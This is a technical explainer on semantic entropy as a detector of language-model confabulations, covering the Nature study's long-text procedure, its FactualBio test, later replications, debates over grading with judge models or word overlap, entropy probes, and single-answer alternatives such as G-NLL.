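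Suppose a biography of an invented architect, Anna Berg, contains the claim "Berg studied architecture in Vienna". Three of the six questions are about the city, and the model's three answers to each are Vienna, Graz and Munich. Counting the original claim, Vienna appears twice and the other cities once each, so each question scores 1.04. The other three questions are about what she studied, and every answer is architecture, so they score zero. The average is 0.52. The city is probably a guess, but averaging in the questions about her subject halves the claim's score.

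Farquhar and colleagues call question writing the main source of error in the procedure. The questions are sometimes poorly aimed or miss an obvious aspect of the claim, so the team runs the prompt twice.

They also changed how the program decides whether two answers match. It used GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers, but for biographies it used DeBERTa, the small entailment model, which gave a higher AUROC on their training data. DeBERTa misses somewhat more genuine matches than the larger models do, so they loosened the rule to count two answers as a match if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other. Under this rule "1998" and "1 October 1998", which the strict rule separated in the BSkyB example, should fall into one cluster. However, a vague answer can now match several precise ones. "Austria" is compatible with both Vienna and Graz, so the method may underestimate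 the uncertainty of a model that gets the country right but guesses the city.

GPT-4 also declined to answer some of the questions, which the open models rarely did in the earlier experiments. Ordinary clustering would group three replies of "unknown" together and treat the agreement as a sign of confidence. The program therefore sets the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers contain "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear".

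The method takes many model calls because it needs 18 short answers for each claim, or 126 for a paragraph with seven claims. It also needs calls to split the text and write the questions.

### The FactualBio test

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on FactualBio, a collection of biographies they built. They drew 21 people at random from WikiBio, an existing set of Wikipedia biographies. All had Wikipedia pages but no extensive coverage elsewhere, which made errors likely. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote a paragraph about each person. The paragraphs averaged 442 characters, or roughly 70 words, so even these "longer" texts were short.

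The researchers checked all 150 factual claims in the 21 paragraphs by hand and found 45 false. This grading is more reliable than the grading in the question-answering experiments, where GPT-4 marked the answers. As before, though, the method is scored on detecting every false claim, whether or not it is a confabulation.

Without GPT-4's token probabilities or hidden states, Farquhar and colleagues could not compute naive entropy or embedding regression. They compared semantic entropy with two methods that ask GPT-4 for its own opinion:

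- A plain self-check shows GPT-4 the text so far and the claim, and asks whether the claim is likely to be true.
- An adapted P(True) uses the questions and regenerated answers from the procedure above. It puts each prompt to GPT-4 ten times and takes the share of "yes" replies as the confidence score.

The experiment did not include naive entropy for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the result is due to clustering by meaning. The adapted P(True) may also be weaker than the version in the earlier tests, which had up to 20 graded examples in its prompt. Farquhar and colleagues mention no such examples for the adapted version.

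Semantic entropy had the highest AUROC and AURAC. Farquhar and colleagues describe its lead over both baselines as substantial, but they show the scores only in a bar chart, without figures in the text. Before any claims are rejected, 70% are true. As the detectors reject the most suspect claims, semantic entropy gives the best accuracy until 20% have been rejected, after which P(True) is slightly more accurate.

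That crossover comes early, because 30% of the claims were false and even a perfect detector would have to reject 30% to remove them all. Semantic entropy was therefore better for removing the worst claims, while P(True) was slightly better for keeping only the safest ones.

### How much can 150 claims show?

The test set is small, and a standard formula by James Hanley and Barbara McNeil gives a sense of the resulting uncertainty. If A is the AUROC, m the number of false claims and n the number of true ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

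σ² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (mn)

If A = 0.8, close to what semantic entropy scored on sentence-length answers, then with m = 45 and n = 105 the variance is (0.16 + 1.17 + 7.40) / 4,725 = 0.00185, and the standard error is about 0.043. A measured AUROC of 0.80 would then be compatible with a true value from about 0.72 to 0.88.

The formula assumes that the claims are independent, but they come from only 21 paragraphs, about seven from each. If GPT-4 has little information about a person, several claims about that person are likely to be false together. Later answers also depend on the text so far, so an early mistake can affect the rest. The usual correction for grouped data multiplies the variance by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the size of the group and ρ is the correlation within it. This is only a rough guide for an AUROC, but a modest ρ of 0.2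 would raise the standard error to about 0.06.

Comparing two detectors on the same claims is somewhat easier, because part of the chance variation affects both. If one detector had an AUROC of 0.8 and the other 0.7, and their errors of estimate had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.05 before any correction for grouping. A lead of 0.10 would be suggestive but not secure. The crossover with P(True) is even weaker evidence, because only 120 claims remain after 20% are rejected, and a single claim moves the accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. A "narrow edge" could be one or two claims. FactualBio is good evidence that the procedure can work, but it provides little evidence about the size of its advantage and none about texts other than biographies.

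### Larger tests with newer models

Two later studies used thousands of claims and came to opposite conclusions about the question-based approach.

Bouchard and colleagues at the American health company CVS Health tested the method on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model wrote biographies of 500 people from the FActScore benchmark and 400 texts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. A language model split the texts into claims, about 25 per text, and checked each claim against the relevant Wikipedia article.

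They compared methods that question the model about each claim with a simpler one, close in spirit to SelfCheckGPT. The simpler method has the model write the whole text ten more times and measures how strongly those versions imply the claim. It had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79 on the biographies and 0.67 to 0.72 on the other texts. The best question-based score for each model was 0.62 to 0.65 on the biographies and 0.56 to 0.59 on the others, little better than chance. Semantic entropy was one of several ways they scored the answers, and usually not the best. Asking a model to state its confidence in a claim also worked better than questioning it about the claim.

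Bouchard and colleagues explain the poor results with the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor". Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, and a model that knows them all may give a different one each time. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has one correct answer, but the question reveals it. A sentence listing all five professions would be easier to turn into a question, because only the complete list would be correct. Bouchard and colleagues note that the Nature study got better results with coarser claims, each combining several small facts. They also wrote one question per claim instead of six. Their results therefore show that the method's performance depends on how finely the text is divided, but they don't directly test the 2024 procedure.

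In *SeSE*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) adapted discrete semantic entropy to long texts as a baseline for their own method. They tested DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on 7,407 claims about people and things with Wikipedia pages, drawn from FActScore and another collection, PopQA. On average, 28% of DeepSeek's claims and 25% of Gemini's were false. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

| Texts and model | Semantic entropy | P(True) | SelfCheckGPT | Zhao and colleagues' method |
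|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| PopQA, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| FActScore, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| PopQA, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy came second in every row, which is useful support for it because the researchers had no reason to favor a competing method. But SelfCheckGPT came far behind, whereas a similar method did best by a wide margin in Bouchard and colleagues' tests. The studies used different models, different claims and different models to judge entailment (GPT-5 mini in one, DeBERTa in the other), and any of these differences could explain the reversal. On long texts, semantic entropy's performance has ranged from nearly useless to good, depending on choices that the user has to make.

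### Repairing the questions

Gal's group has since revised the procedure. Li, Channing and colleagues (2026), in *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling*, use a modified semantic entropy to catch errors while the model is still writing. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, they address two weaknesses in the questions. A question that refers to "he" or "the company" may not make clear who or what it is about, so they add the subject's name to every claim. Some questions have several valid answers, as in the Katherine Ryan example, so they instruct the model to list all of them.

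The summary also gives results for FactualBio with Qwen3-32B, an open model. The 2024 procedure had an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.70 for P(True), 0.58 for the self-check and 0.73 for the revised version of the procedure. P(True) scored higher than the original procedure on the dataset that Farquhar and colleagues built to test it, though with a different model. If the test used the same 150 claims, each score has a standard error of about 0.05, so neither P(True)'s lead nor the improvement from the revision is firmly established.

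The larger gain comes from how Li and colleagues use the scores. The model writes one sentence at a time. If the detector flags every claim in the sentence as doubtful, the program discards it. If only some are doubtful, the model rewrites the sentence with the reliable claims alone and continues from the revised text. This is meant to stop early errors from causing later ones. If several new sentences in a row fail, the program stops writing.

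On FActScore biographies, Papernotes reports that this raised the share of correct claims for Qwen3-32B from 52% to 74%, and to 78% with a stricter setting. The number of correct claims per text also rose, from 9.7 to 11.7, or 11.1 with the stricter setting. But the model answered fewer requests (93%, or 82% with the stricter setting, down from 99.5%) and used 10 to 50 times as much computation. With plain token-level entropy as the detector, the share of correct claims still reached 70%, so much of the gain seems to come from discarding and rewriting sentences rather than from measuring uncertainty over meanings.

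### Reading the model's hidden states instead

Another way to reduce the computation is to avoid repeated sampling. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, much like the embedding regression in the earlier tests. Han and colleagues, also from Gal's group, reported in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (2025) that probes using a single sample did about as well on long texts as methods that draw many.

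*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports a much wider gap. The study looked for invented names, dates and citations instead of whole claims, and used web searches to label the fabricated words in a model's text. Probes trained on those labels can flag an invented name as the model writes it. On long texts from Llama 3.3 70B, the probes scored 0.90 and semantic entropy scored 0.71, according to the abstract on the website of MATS, a research training program. Asking the models to judge their own long texts gave scores of 0.58 to 0.68.

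The comparison gives the probes an advantage because they were trained on labeled examples of the errors they had to find, while semantic entropy used no examples. Probes also require access to a model's hidden states, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Someone who can only send questions to a commercial model still has to rely on sampling or on the model's own ratings of its claims.

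## What did outside experts say when the paper appeared, and how have their doubts fared?

*Nature* published the paper on 19 June 2024 alongside a commentary by Karin Verspoor, who was dean of the computing school at RMIT University in Australia and had no part in the study. She described the method as "fighting fire with fire", because one model answers the question, a second sorts the answers by meaning, and a third decides whether the first was right. She wrote that evaluating such a method with another language model "does seem circular, and might be biased", according to the publisher's press release in Scimex's *Could AI help us detect when AI is lying?*. In Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?*, she welcomed new ways to detect confabulations but added that this paper covers only "one little corner of this space".

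The Oxford team agrees with the second remark. In the University of Oxford's announcement, Farquhar called the method "only part of the story" and said the most dangerous failures come from systems that do something bad while "confident and systematic". The charge of circularity is more serious for the paper, because biased grading would undermine its reported scores.

### How circular is the grading?

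The grading in the sentence-length experiments was less circular than Verspoor's remark might suggest, because the prompt included the reference answer and GPT-4 did not have to supply it from memory. People checked the claims in the biography test, so its grading was not circular in this way.

The remaining worry is that GPT-3.5, which sorted the answers by meaning, and GPT-4, which checked the model's answer against the reference answer, did nearly the same job and might have made the same mistakes. In the BSkyB example from earlier, GPT-3.5 raised a false alarm by treating a year and a full date as different answers. The model's answer and the reference answer differed in the same way. If GPT-4 had been equally strict, it would have marked the model's answer wrong, and the false alarm would have counted as a correct detection.

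Farquhar and colleagues anticipated the objection and checked both models against human judgment. The main text gives no figures for either check and refers readers to the supplement.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when a faulty grader matters. If the grader's errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, the measured AUROC moves toward 0.5 but favors no detector. In the simplest case, suppose that a share α of the answers marked wrong are really right, and a share β of those marked right are really wrong. Then

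measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

A detector with a true AUROC of 0.79 would score 0.76 if both shares were 5% and 0.69 if both were 17%. Every detector's lead over chance would shrink by the same factor, so their ranking would stay the same. If the grading errors were random, the paper's 0.790 would therefore be too low.

If the errors do correlate with the detector's scores, as in the imagined BSkyB case, the comparison favors some detectors, and a larger test set will not remove the bias. Santilli and colleagues demonstrate this with answer length, which affects many detectors and many grading rules. They warn that other shared biases, such as one toward a certain writing style, would be harder to find. They did not measure whether a clustering model and a grading model tend to make the same mistakes, so that part of Verspoor's objection remains open.

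### How well do judge models agree with people?

Santilli and colleagues, most of them at Apple, had four people and a judge model grade the same 450 answers. They measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The model's kappa with the four people ranged from 0.80 to 0.85, and the people's kappa with one another ranged from 0.83 to 0.86. The model therefore graded almost as well as another person would have.

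Newer judges have done about as well or better on factual questions. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), three graduate annotators checked GPT-5.6-Sol's verdicts on answers from four leading models. They agreed with 90% to 93% of the verdicts (kappa 0.82 to 0.88). GPT-5.6-Sol was itself one of the four models, so the test also provides a small check on circularity. Compared with the human graders, it scored itself 2.0 percentage points higher and the other models 0.9 to 1.5 points higher. This could be a slight preference for its own answers or just chance.

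Other tests have been less reassuring. In *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini matched the majority of three annotators on 83 of 100 verdicts about open-ended answers. With so few verdicts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 90%. This result doesn't contradict the others, because the judge was a smaller model and the answers were harder to grade than a name or date. But it supports the advice of Santilli and colleagues to check a judge model against people whenever the task changes.

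Researchers can also avoid this circularity by using human graders. *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy* put examination questions for British obstetricians and gynaecologists to GPT-4o ten times each and had clinicians judge the correctness of 105 answers. Most studies in this field grade automatically because human grading is expensive.

### What does word-overlap grading distort?

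Many studies of hallucination detectors count the words that an answer shares with the reference answer instead of using a judge model. This takes less computation and avoids the circularity Verspoor pointed out, but works much worse. Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, examined one such measure, ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common, allowing gaps, and turns its length into a score from 0 to 1. They counted an answer as right if it scored at least 0.3.

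Like the F1 score in the gorilla example, ROUGE-L can fail a correct answer for being a full sentence, and it can also pass a wrong one. In one of their examples, a model was asked how many episodes a television season had, and it answered "23 episodes". The reference answer is "24 episodes", so half of the words match, and the model's answer scores 0.5 and passes.

Janiak and colleagues had three people grade 200 answers, chosen to include cases where ROUGE and a judge model, GPT-4o mini, disagreed. The agreement score with the human verdicts was 0.72 for the judge model and 0.14 for ROUGE. Of the answers ROUGE marked as errors, only 40% were errors, compared with 74% of those the judge marked as errors. Because they picked difficult cases, these figures exaggerate how often either method fails on ordinary answers.

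They then graded the same detectors both ways on three of the Nature study's question collections. Besides semantic entropy, the table includes Eigenscore, which measures how much the samples' hidden states vary; perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own wording; and answer length. The figures are average AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge model | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge model |
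|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

When answers were graded with ROUGE, which measures word overlap, answer length was the best "detector" in the table, because ROUGE marks long answers as wrong even when they are correct. When the judge model graded them instead, semantic entropy scored highest for both models, an advantage that grading with ROUGE had hidden. With Mistral, semantic entropy's score fell somewhat, but the other methods' scores fell far more.

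The drop of up to 45.9% that Janiak and colleagues report in their abstract is also smaller than it sounds. It refers to perplexity's score on one collection, which fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That is a drop of 31% from the original score, but they divided the difference by the lower score.

Their claim that length can rival semantic entropy holds mainly when the prompt includes five short example answers. There, the variation in length among Llama's samples scored 0.751 and semantic entropy 0.773. With Mistral, the average length scored 0.713 and semantic entropy 0.732. Refusals may explain part of this. Llama declined to answer 22% of the SQuAD questions in that setting, and the researchers counted refusals as errors. A refusal usually takes a sentence where an answer takes a word or two, so length can detect it, but semantic entropy misses it because ten refusals have the same meaning and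 therefore an entropy of zero.

The criticism applies to the Nature paper's short-phrase experiments, where Farquhar and colleagues graded by F1 score, but not to its main results, which don't depend on word overlap. Both critical papers misstate the grading rule. Janiak and colleagues credit their ROUGE cutoff of 0.3 to the Nature paper, and Santilli and colleagues also list a cutoff of 0.3 for it. The Nature paper actually required a score above 0.5, a stricter cutoff that would have rejected "23 episodes".

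Grading answers by overlap, as ROUGE does, is less reliable when the model doesn't keep them short. On NQ-Open, with example answers in the prompt, the judge model marked 29% of Llama's answers correct and ROUGE marked 28%. Without examples, Mistral often ignored the instruction to be brief, and the figures were 39% and 8%. The short answers in Oxford's experiments averaged about 15 characters in the setup that Kossen and colleagues describe, so overlap grading probably distorted those results only modestly, but the sentence-length results deserve more trust.

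### Is it worth paying for ten answers?

Scientific American noted that generating repeated answers adds to the already high energy use of these systems. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher formerly at Oxford, told the magazine that "there's always the cost-benefit trade-off," but he thought it worthwhile to "sample a bit more and pay a little extra" to avoid hallucinations. Gal made a similar argument in the Oxford computer science department's announcement, calling the computation "a small price to pay" where reliability matters.

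That argument is good for a medical question but weak for a casual chat. Gal's group seems to have seen the problem. In the same month as the Nature paper, Kossen and colleagues called the five- to tenfold increase in computation "a major hurdle" to adoption and proposed the semantic entropy probe to avoid most of it.

The probe is a logistic regression that estimates semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer. To train it, the researchers have the model answer a question once and store the hidden state near the end of the answer. They then draw ten more samples and compute the discrete semantic entropy as usual. After doing this for 1,000 to 2,000 questions, they split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups at the cutoff that minimizes variation within the groups. The regression learns to predict a question's group from the hidden state. Only training requires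 the ten extra samples, so a new question needs just one answer and a trivial calculation.

Because the probe is trained to predict entropy instead of correctness, it needs no reference answers and can be trained on any questions, including ones whose answers nobody knows.

Kossen and colleagues tested probes on five models and four question collections. The AUROC for telling high from low entropy was between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and collection. Some of the highest scores came from Llama 2 7B on BioASQ and probably overstate how well the method works. BioASQ has many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because few answers are possible. A probe can therefore score well there by recognizing the type of question. Probes also worked, slightly less well, on the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. A system could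 use such a probe to decline a question or look up a source without first generating an answer.

In another experiment they added passages containing the answers to the TriviaQA questions. The average semantic entropy of Llama 2 7B fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's estimates fell too, although it was trained without passages. This is good evidence that the probe picks up the model's uncertainty and not just the topic or wording of a question.

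For the harder task of finding wrong answers, the researchers compared the entropy probe with an accuracy probe, which learns from graded answers and resembles the embedding regression in the Nature study. When the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, the two performed about equally, with average differences ranging from 2 points in favor of the accuracy probe to 3 points in favor of the entropy probe (on a scale where an AUROC of 1 is 100 points). On collections that neither had seen, the entropy probe did better for every model, by 2 to 10 points. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model itself and so looks similar across subjects, while an accuracy probe may learn which topics in its training set were easy.

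On unseen collections, the entropy probes came close to full sampling but did not match it. *SEReDeEP* (2025), which describes a detector that uses these probes for systems that answer from retrieved documents, gives a second-hand estimate of the loss at about 10% of precision. Like semantic entropy, the probes presumably also miss errors that a model makes consistently, and like other probes they require access to the model's hidden states.

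A company without that access can try to get more out of fewer samples. Entropy computed by counting n samples can never exceed log n, so five samples give at most 1.61 and ten at most 2.30, even if the model has twenty equally likely answers and a true entropy of 3.00. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) confirms that discrete semantic entropy comes out too low and corrects it by estimating how many meanings the samples have missed. The paper reports that its corrected estimates of the number of meanings flag wrong answers as well as or better than many leading alternatives. Ciosek and colleagues at Spotify use a Bayesian method, which combines the samples with prior assumptions, to get a better estimate from the same number of samples.

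Probes have meanwhile become a serious rival to the sampling approach. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 detectors on 12 open models and concluded that much of the field's reported progress is due to flaws in how its benchmarks were built. A crude program that only compared texts scored almost perfectly on some of the benchmarks. When they controlled for these flaws, most established detectors performed close to chance. The consistent exceptions were two probes trained on labeled examples to read hidden states, one of which was Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own.

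### What would a certainty button show?

Farquhar told TIME that OpenAI could in theory add a button to ChatGPT that gives users a certainty score for an answer, and that developers could build the method into tools for high-stakes work. He also said of a lawyer fined for filing invented citations, "This would have saved him." The method could plausibly have flagged the citations if ChatGPT would have invented different cases each time, but the Nature study did not test legal citations, and the lawyer would have had to heed the warning.

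A button needs a number that users can interpret, and the press coverage shows how easily they might misread it. TIME reported that the method can tell correct from incorrect answers "approximately 79% of the time". Scientific American wrote of "about 10 percent more accuracy" than earlier methods. Both figures come from the AUROC, which measures how well a method ranks a wrong answer against a right one. A user has a single answer and doesn't know whether it is right. In the earlier illustration of a model that is right 95% of the time, a detector with this AUROC classified 73% of the answers correctly. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify 95% correctly but catch no errors.

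Scientific American also suggested that the method could pick out "Rome" as the odd one among several answers that put the Eiffel Tower in Paris. Semantic entropy can't do that on its own, because it gives a score to the question and not to each answer.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told TIME that the work was "nice research" but that it was "very unclear" how far anyone could integrate it into a deployed chatbot. He observed that hallucination rates were falling as models improved, but he expected people to give better models harder tasks, so that there would always be a boundary where the models became unreliable.

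His caution about integration has held up well. A chatbot's reply often runs to several paragraphs, and the Nature procedure for longer texts needs well over a hundred extra answers to check a short biography. As models make fewer mistakes, a larger share of the warnings are false alarms. Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows interest among researchers and some companies, but no mass-market chatbot that displays a semantic entropy score. Companies may use the method internally without announcing it.

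Researchers have adopted semantic entropy most readily. LM-Polygraph, a software library for measuring the uncertainty of language models, includes an implementation (*Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy*), but it works only with models whose internal probabilities are available. In medicine, the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a "safety gate in clinical workflows", without reporting that any hospital uses it.

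The clearest interest from industry comes from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks. *Towards Transparent AI Grading*, by its researchers Iyer, Ravikiran and colleagues (2025), applied the method to automatically marking students' short answers. They had GPT-4 write several explanations for each mark it gave, grouped the explanations by meaning and computed the entropy. The entropy was higher where human markers disagreed and in tasks that required interpretation. A school could use this measure to send doubtful cases to a teacher, which is easier to arrange than a warning in the middle of a conversation.

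In April 2026, the company also listed the technique in its Technology Radar, a regular guide to tools and methods for software developers. The entry, Thoughtworks' *LLM evaluation using semantic entropy* (2026), rates it "Assess", which means it is worth a look and ranks below "Trial" and "Adopt". The technique is no longer in the current edition, but Thoughtworks explains that it lacks the time to keep reviewing old entries, so the omission does not mean it has rejected the method.

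## Do the results hold when other researchers rerun the method?

Farquhar and colleagues released their code, so other researchers can check their results directly. Few have done only that. Most later scores for semantic entropy come from people who wanted to extend the method or to beat it, and the weight of a score depends on what its authors were doing:

- Researchers who rerun the original procedure on the original models test whether the published scores were right.
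- Researchers who apply the method to newer models, other languages or other subjects test how widely it works. A lower score there does not make the original score wrong.
- Researchers who propose a rival method often include semantic entropy as a baseline. They have little reason to set it up with care, and their own method looks better if it does badly.

Several scores in the earlier sections come from papers that proposed competing methods. The teams of Nikitin, Raveendran and Zhao each ran semantic entropy to compare it with their own method. Nikitin's team had less reason to put semantic entropy at a disadvantage, because two of its members, Kossen and Gal, had also worked on the Nature paper.

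### The closest rerun

Ciosek and colleagues at Spotify came closest to repeating the Nature experiments. They started from the published code, kept the sampling temperature of 1, and graded one extra answer sampled at a temperature of 0.1. They reran the method on Llama 2 7B, which Farquhar and colleagues had tested, and applied it to two newer models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 24B.

The researchers did this work to test their own statistical technique, which estimates semantic entropy from fewer samples. They had a reason to make the standard version look worse than their technique, but also to make it look better than unrelated detectors, because their technique was worth having only if semantic entropy beat those detectors.

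They used four of the five Nature collections, omitting BioASQ's biomedical questions. From each collection they took 1,000 questions, compared with Farquhar and colleagues' 400, and generated 100 answers to each question, which took over a week on a high-end graphics processor. They could simulate any smaller number of samples by drawing from the 100. They used 200 questions to tune their own technique and tested all the detectors on the other 800.

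Their setup corresponds to the Nature paper's short-answer experiments. They graded answers by F1 score and clustered them with DeBERTa. The rerun therefore does not test the paper's main result, which came from sentence-length answers that GPT-3.5 clustered and GPT-4 graded.

The table gives AUROCs with five samples per question. The last column uses a simpler signal, the probability the model assigned to its low-temperature answer.

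| Model | Collection | Discrete semantic entropy | P(True) | Likelihood of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | NQ-Open | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 7B | SVAMP | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Llama 2 7B | SQuAD | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | NQ-Open | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SVAMP | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SQuAD | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
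| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Mistral Small 24B | NQ-Open | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | SVAMP | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Mistral Small 24B | SQuAD | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Semantic entropy scored highest in all twelve rows. Its average was 0.77 for both Llama models and 0.76 for Mistral, so it did about equally well on models released from 2023 to 2025. The averages in the Nature paper also varied little between model families.

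The number of samples matters more than OATML's advice that five is plenty suggests. For Llama 2, the average over the four collections was 0.68 with two samples, 0.77 with five and 0.79 with eight. The last figure matches the Nature average, but partly by luck, because the two averages cover different collections, models and answer lengths. For Mistral with only two samples, discrete semantic entropy did worse than P(True) on all four collections and worse than the likelihood of a single answer on three.

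The rerun also supports the Nature paper's finding that counting samples works about as well as using token probabilities. In the Spotify data, both versions average 0.765 over the twelve rows. Without the length correction, the version with token probabilities averages 0.745.

Ciosek and colleagues' error bars account for variation from sampling answers but not from the choice of questions. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, the standard error with 800 questions is still about 0.02 if roughly half the answers are wrong. The four leads over P(True) on Mistral, which range from 0.02 to 0.04, are therefore weak evidence individually, but stronger evidence together because all four are in the same direction.

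### The two bugs

Ciosek and colleagues fixed two bugs in the published code. In rare cases, one bug put two identical answers into different meaning clusters because DeBERTa did not detect that a sentence implies itself. If DeBERTa missed every match, ten copies of the same correct answer would have a semantic entropy of 2.30 instead of zero. The bug would thus raise false alarms on questions that the language model answers consistently, so it probably made semantic entropy look slightly worse than it is.

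The other bug was that the code did not store the probability of the special token a model produces to end an answer. For example, if a model begins its answer with "Paris" 90% of the time and answers "Paris, France" 30% of the time, the code gives the answers "Paris" and "Paris, France" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. These add up to 1.2 because the first figure includes every answer that begins with "Paris". If the model stops after "Paris" in 60% of the answers that begin with it, the correct figures are 0.54 and 0.30.

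The bug could hardly have changed the Nature results much. Discrete semantic entropy does not use the summed probabilities, and the other version rescales them to add up to one. The Spotify technique is more sensitive to the bug because it treats the summed probabilities as minimums for each meaning, and minimums that add up to more than one cannot all be true. Ciosek and colleagues had good reason to fix the bug, but they do not report scores from before and after the fix, so the size of either effect can only be inferred.

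### P(True) and stronger models

P(True) scored between 0.44 and 0.47 on Llama 2, below chance on all four collections, which means the model was slightly more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. It averaged 0.57 on Llama 3.2 and 0.73 on Mistral, where it was only 0.03 behind semantic entropy.

This fits Farquhar and colleagues' expectation that P(True) might become more competitive in very capable models. The Spotify figures suggest that size alone does not explain the improvement, since Llama 3.2 did better than Llama 2 7B with fewer than half as many parameters. Newer training methods may have made models better at judging their own answers.

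The Llama 2 scores are harder to reconcile with the Nature paper, in which P(True) averaged 0.698 over six models. If Llama 2 7B had also scored 0.45 there, the other five would have to average about 0.75. Ciosek and colleagues state that they followed the same procedure but do not explain the result. Whatever the cause, semantic entropy's lead of 0.3 on Llama 2 reflects the failure of P(True). The Mistral comparison is more informative, and the two methods score close to each other there.

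### Is one answer enough?

The competing method that needs the least computation does not resample answers. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* that the probability of a model's single most likely answer is as principled a measure of uncertainty as entropy. They work at Johannes Kepler University Linz in Austria and developed the method themselves.

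Their argument starts from scoring rules, which assign a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known. A rule is "proper" if a forecaster who reports the true probabilities gets the lowest expected penalty. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty for an outcome y is −log p(y). If y is an answer drawn from the model, the expected penalty is

−Σ p(y) log p(y),

which is the entropy over all possible answers. Nobody can add up that sum for a language model, so researchers estimate it by sampling.

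Under the zero-one rule, the penalty is 0 if the outcome is the model's most likely answer, y*, and 1 otherwise. The expected penalty is then simply

1 − p(y*).

The method uses only the probability of the most probable answer, y*, so it needs one answer rather than several samples. Finding y* exactly would mean searching every possible sequence of tokens, so Aichberger and colleagues approximate it with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. They add up the negative logarithms of the token probabilities to get a score called G-NLL, which is high when the model is unsure. Calculating it requires access to token probabilities, but not a second model to compare meanings.

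Under the same framework, entropy and G-NLL both measure how uncertain a model is about its own answer, but not whether the model learned the wrong thing. Measuring that would require comparing the model with many others that fit the training data.

G-NLL also ignores whether the other answers mean the same thing as the most likely one, a weakness that semantic entropy was designed to fix. In the earlier example, a model answered "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. G-NLL uses only the most likely answer, so the score is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If "Rome" replaces "It's Paris", the score is still 0.69, although the model is now far less certain of the facts. This matters little for answers of one or two words, which a model can phrase in few ways, but it should matter more for full sentences.

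Aichberger and colleagues report that G-NLL matches or exceeds the established methods across many models and datasets. They are right that Farquhar and colleagues did not include any single-answer measure among their baselines. The Spotify table fills part of that gap, using an answer drawn at temperature 0.1 because the Nature procedure has no greedy step. That answer should usually be the same as the greedy one or similar to it. The single-answer measure's AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.70, below that of semantic entropy in every row. The researchers in the two studies had opposing stakes in the outcome.

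### A benchmark by a rival team

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, ranked 14 measures on question answering. The team includes all three G-NLL authors, so the benchmark is not neutral. They wanted to show how easily researchers can make a method look better by choosing a convenient way to grade answers (the previous section covers this dispute).

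The researchers counted how often each measure finished in the top three across combinations of model and question set. They first averaged the results over several judge models and prompts as a neutral reference, then picked whichever grading rule made each measure look best.

| Measure | Top three, neutral grading | Top three, most flattering grading |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, with length correction | 56% | 67% |
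| G-NLL | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| P(True) | 25% | 38% |
| Semantic entropy, without length correction | 13% | 33% |
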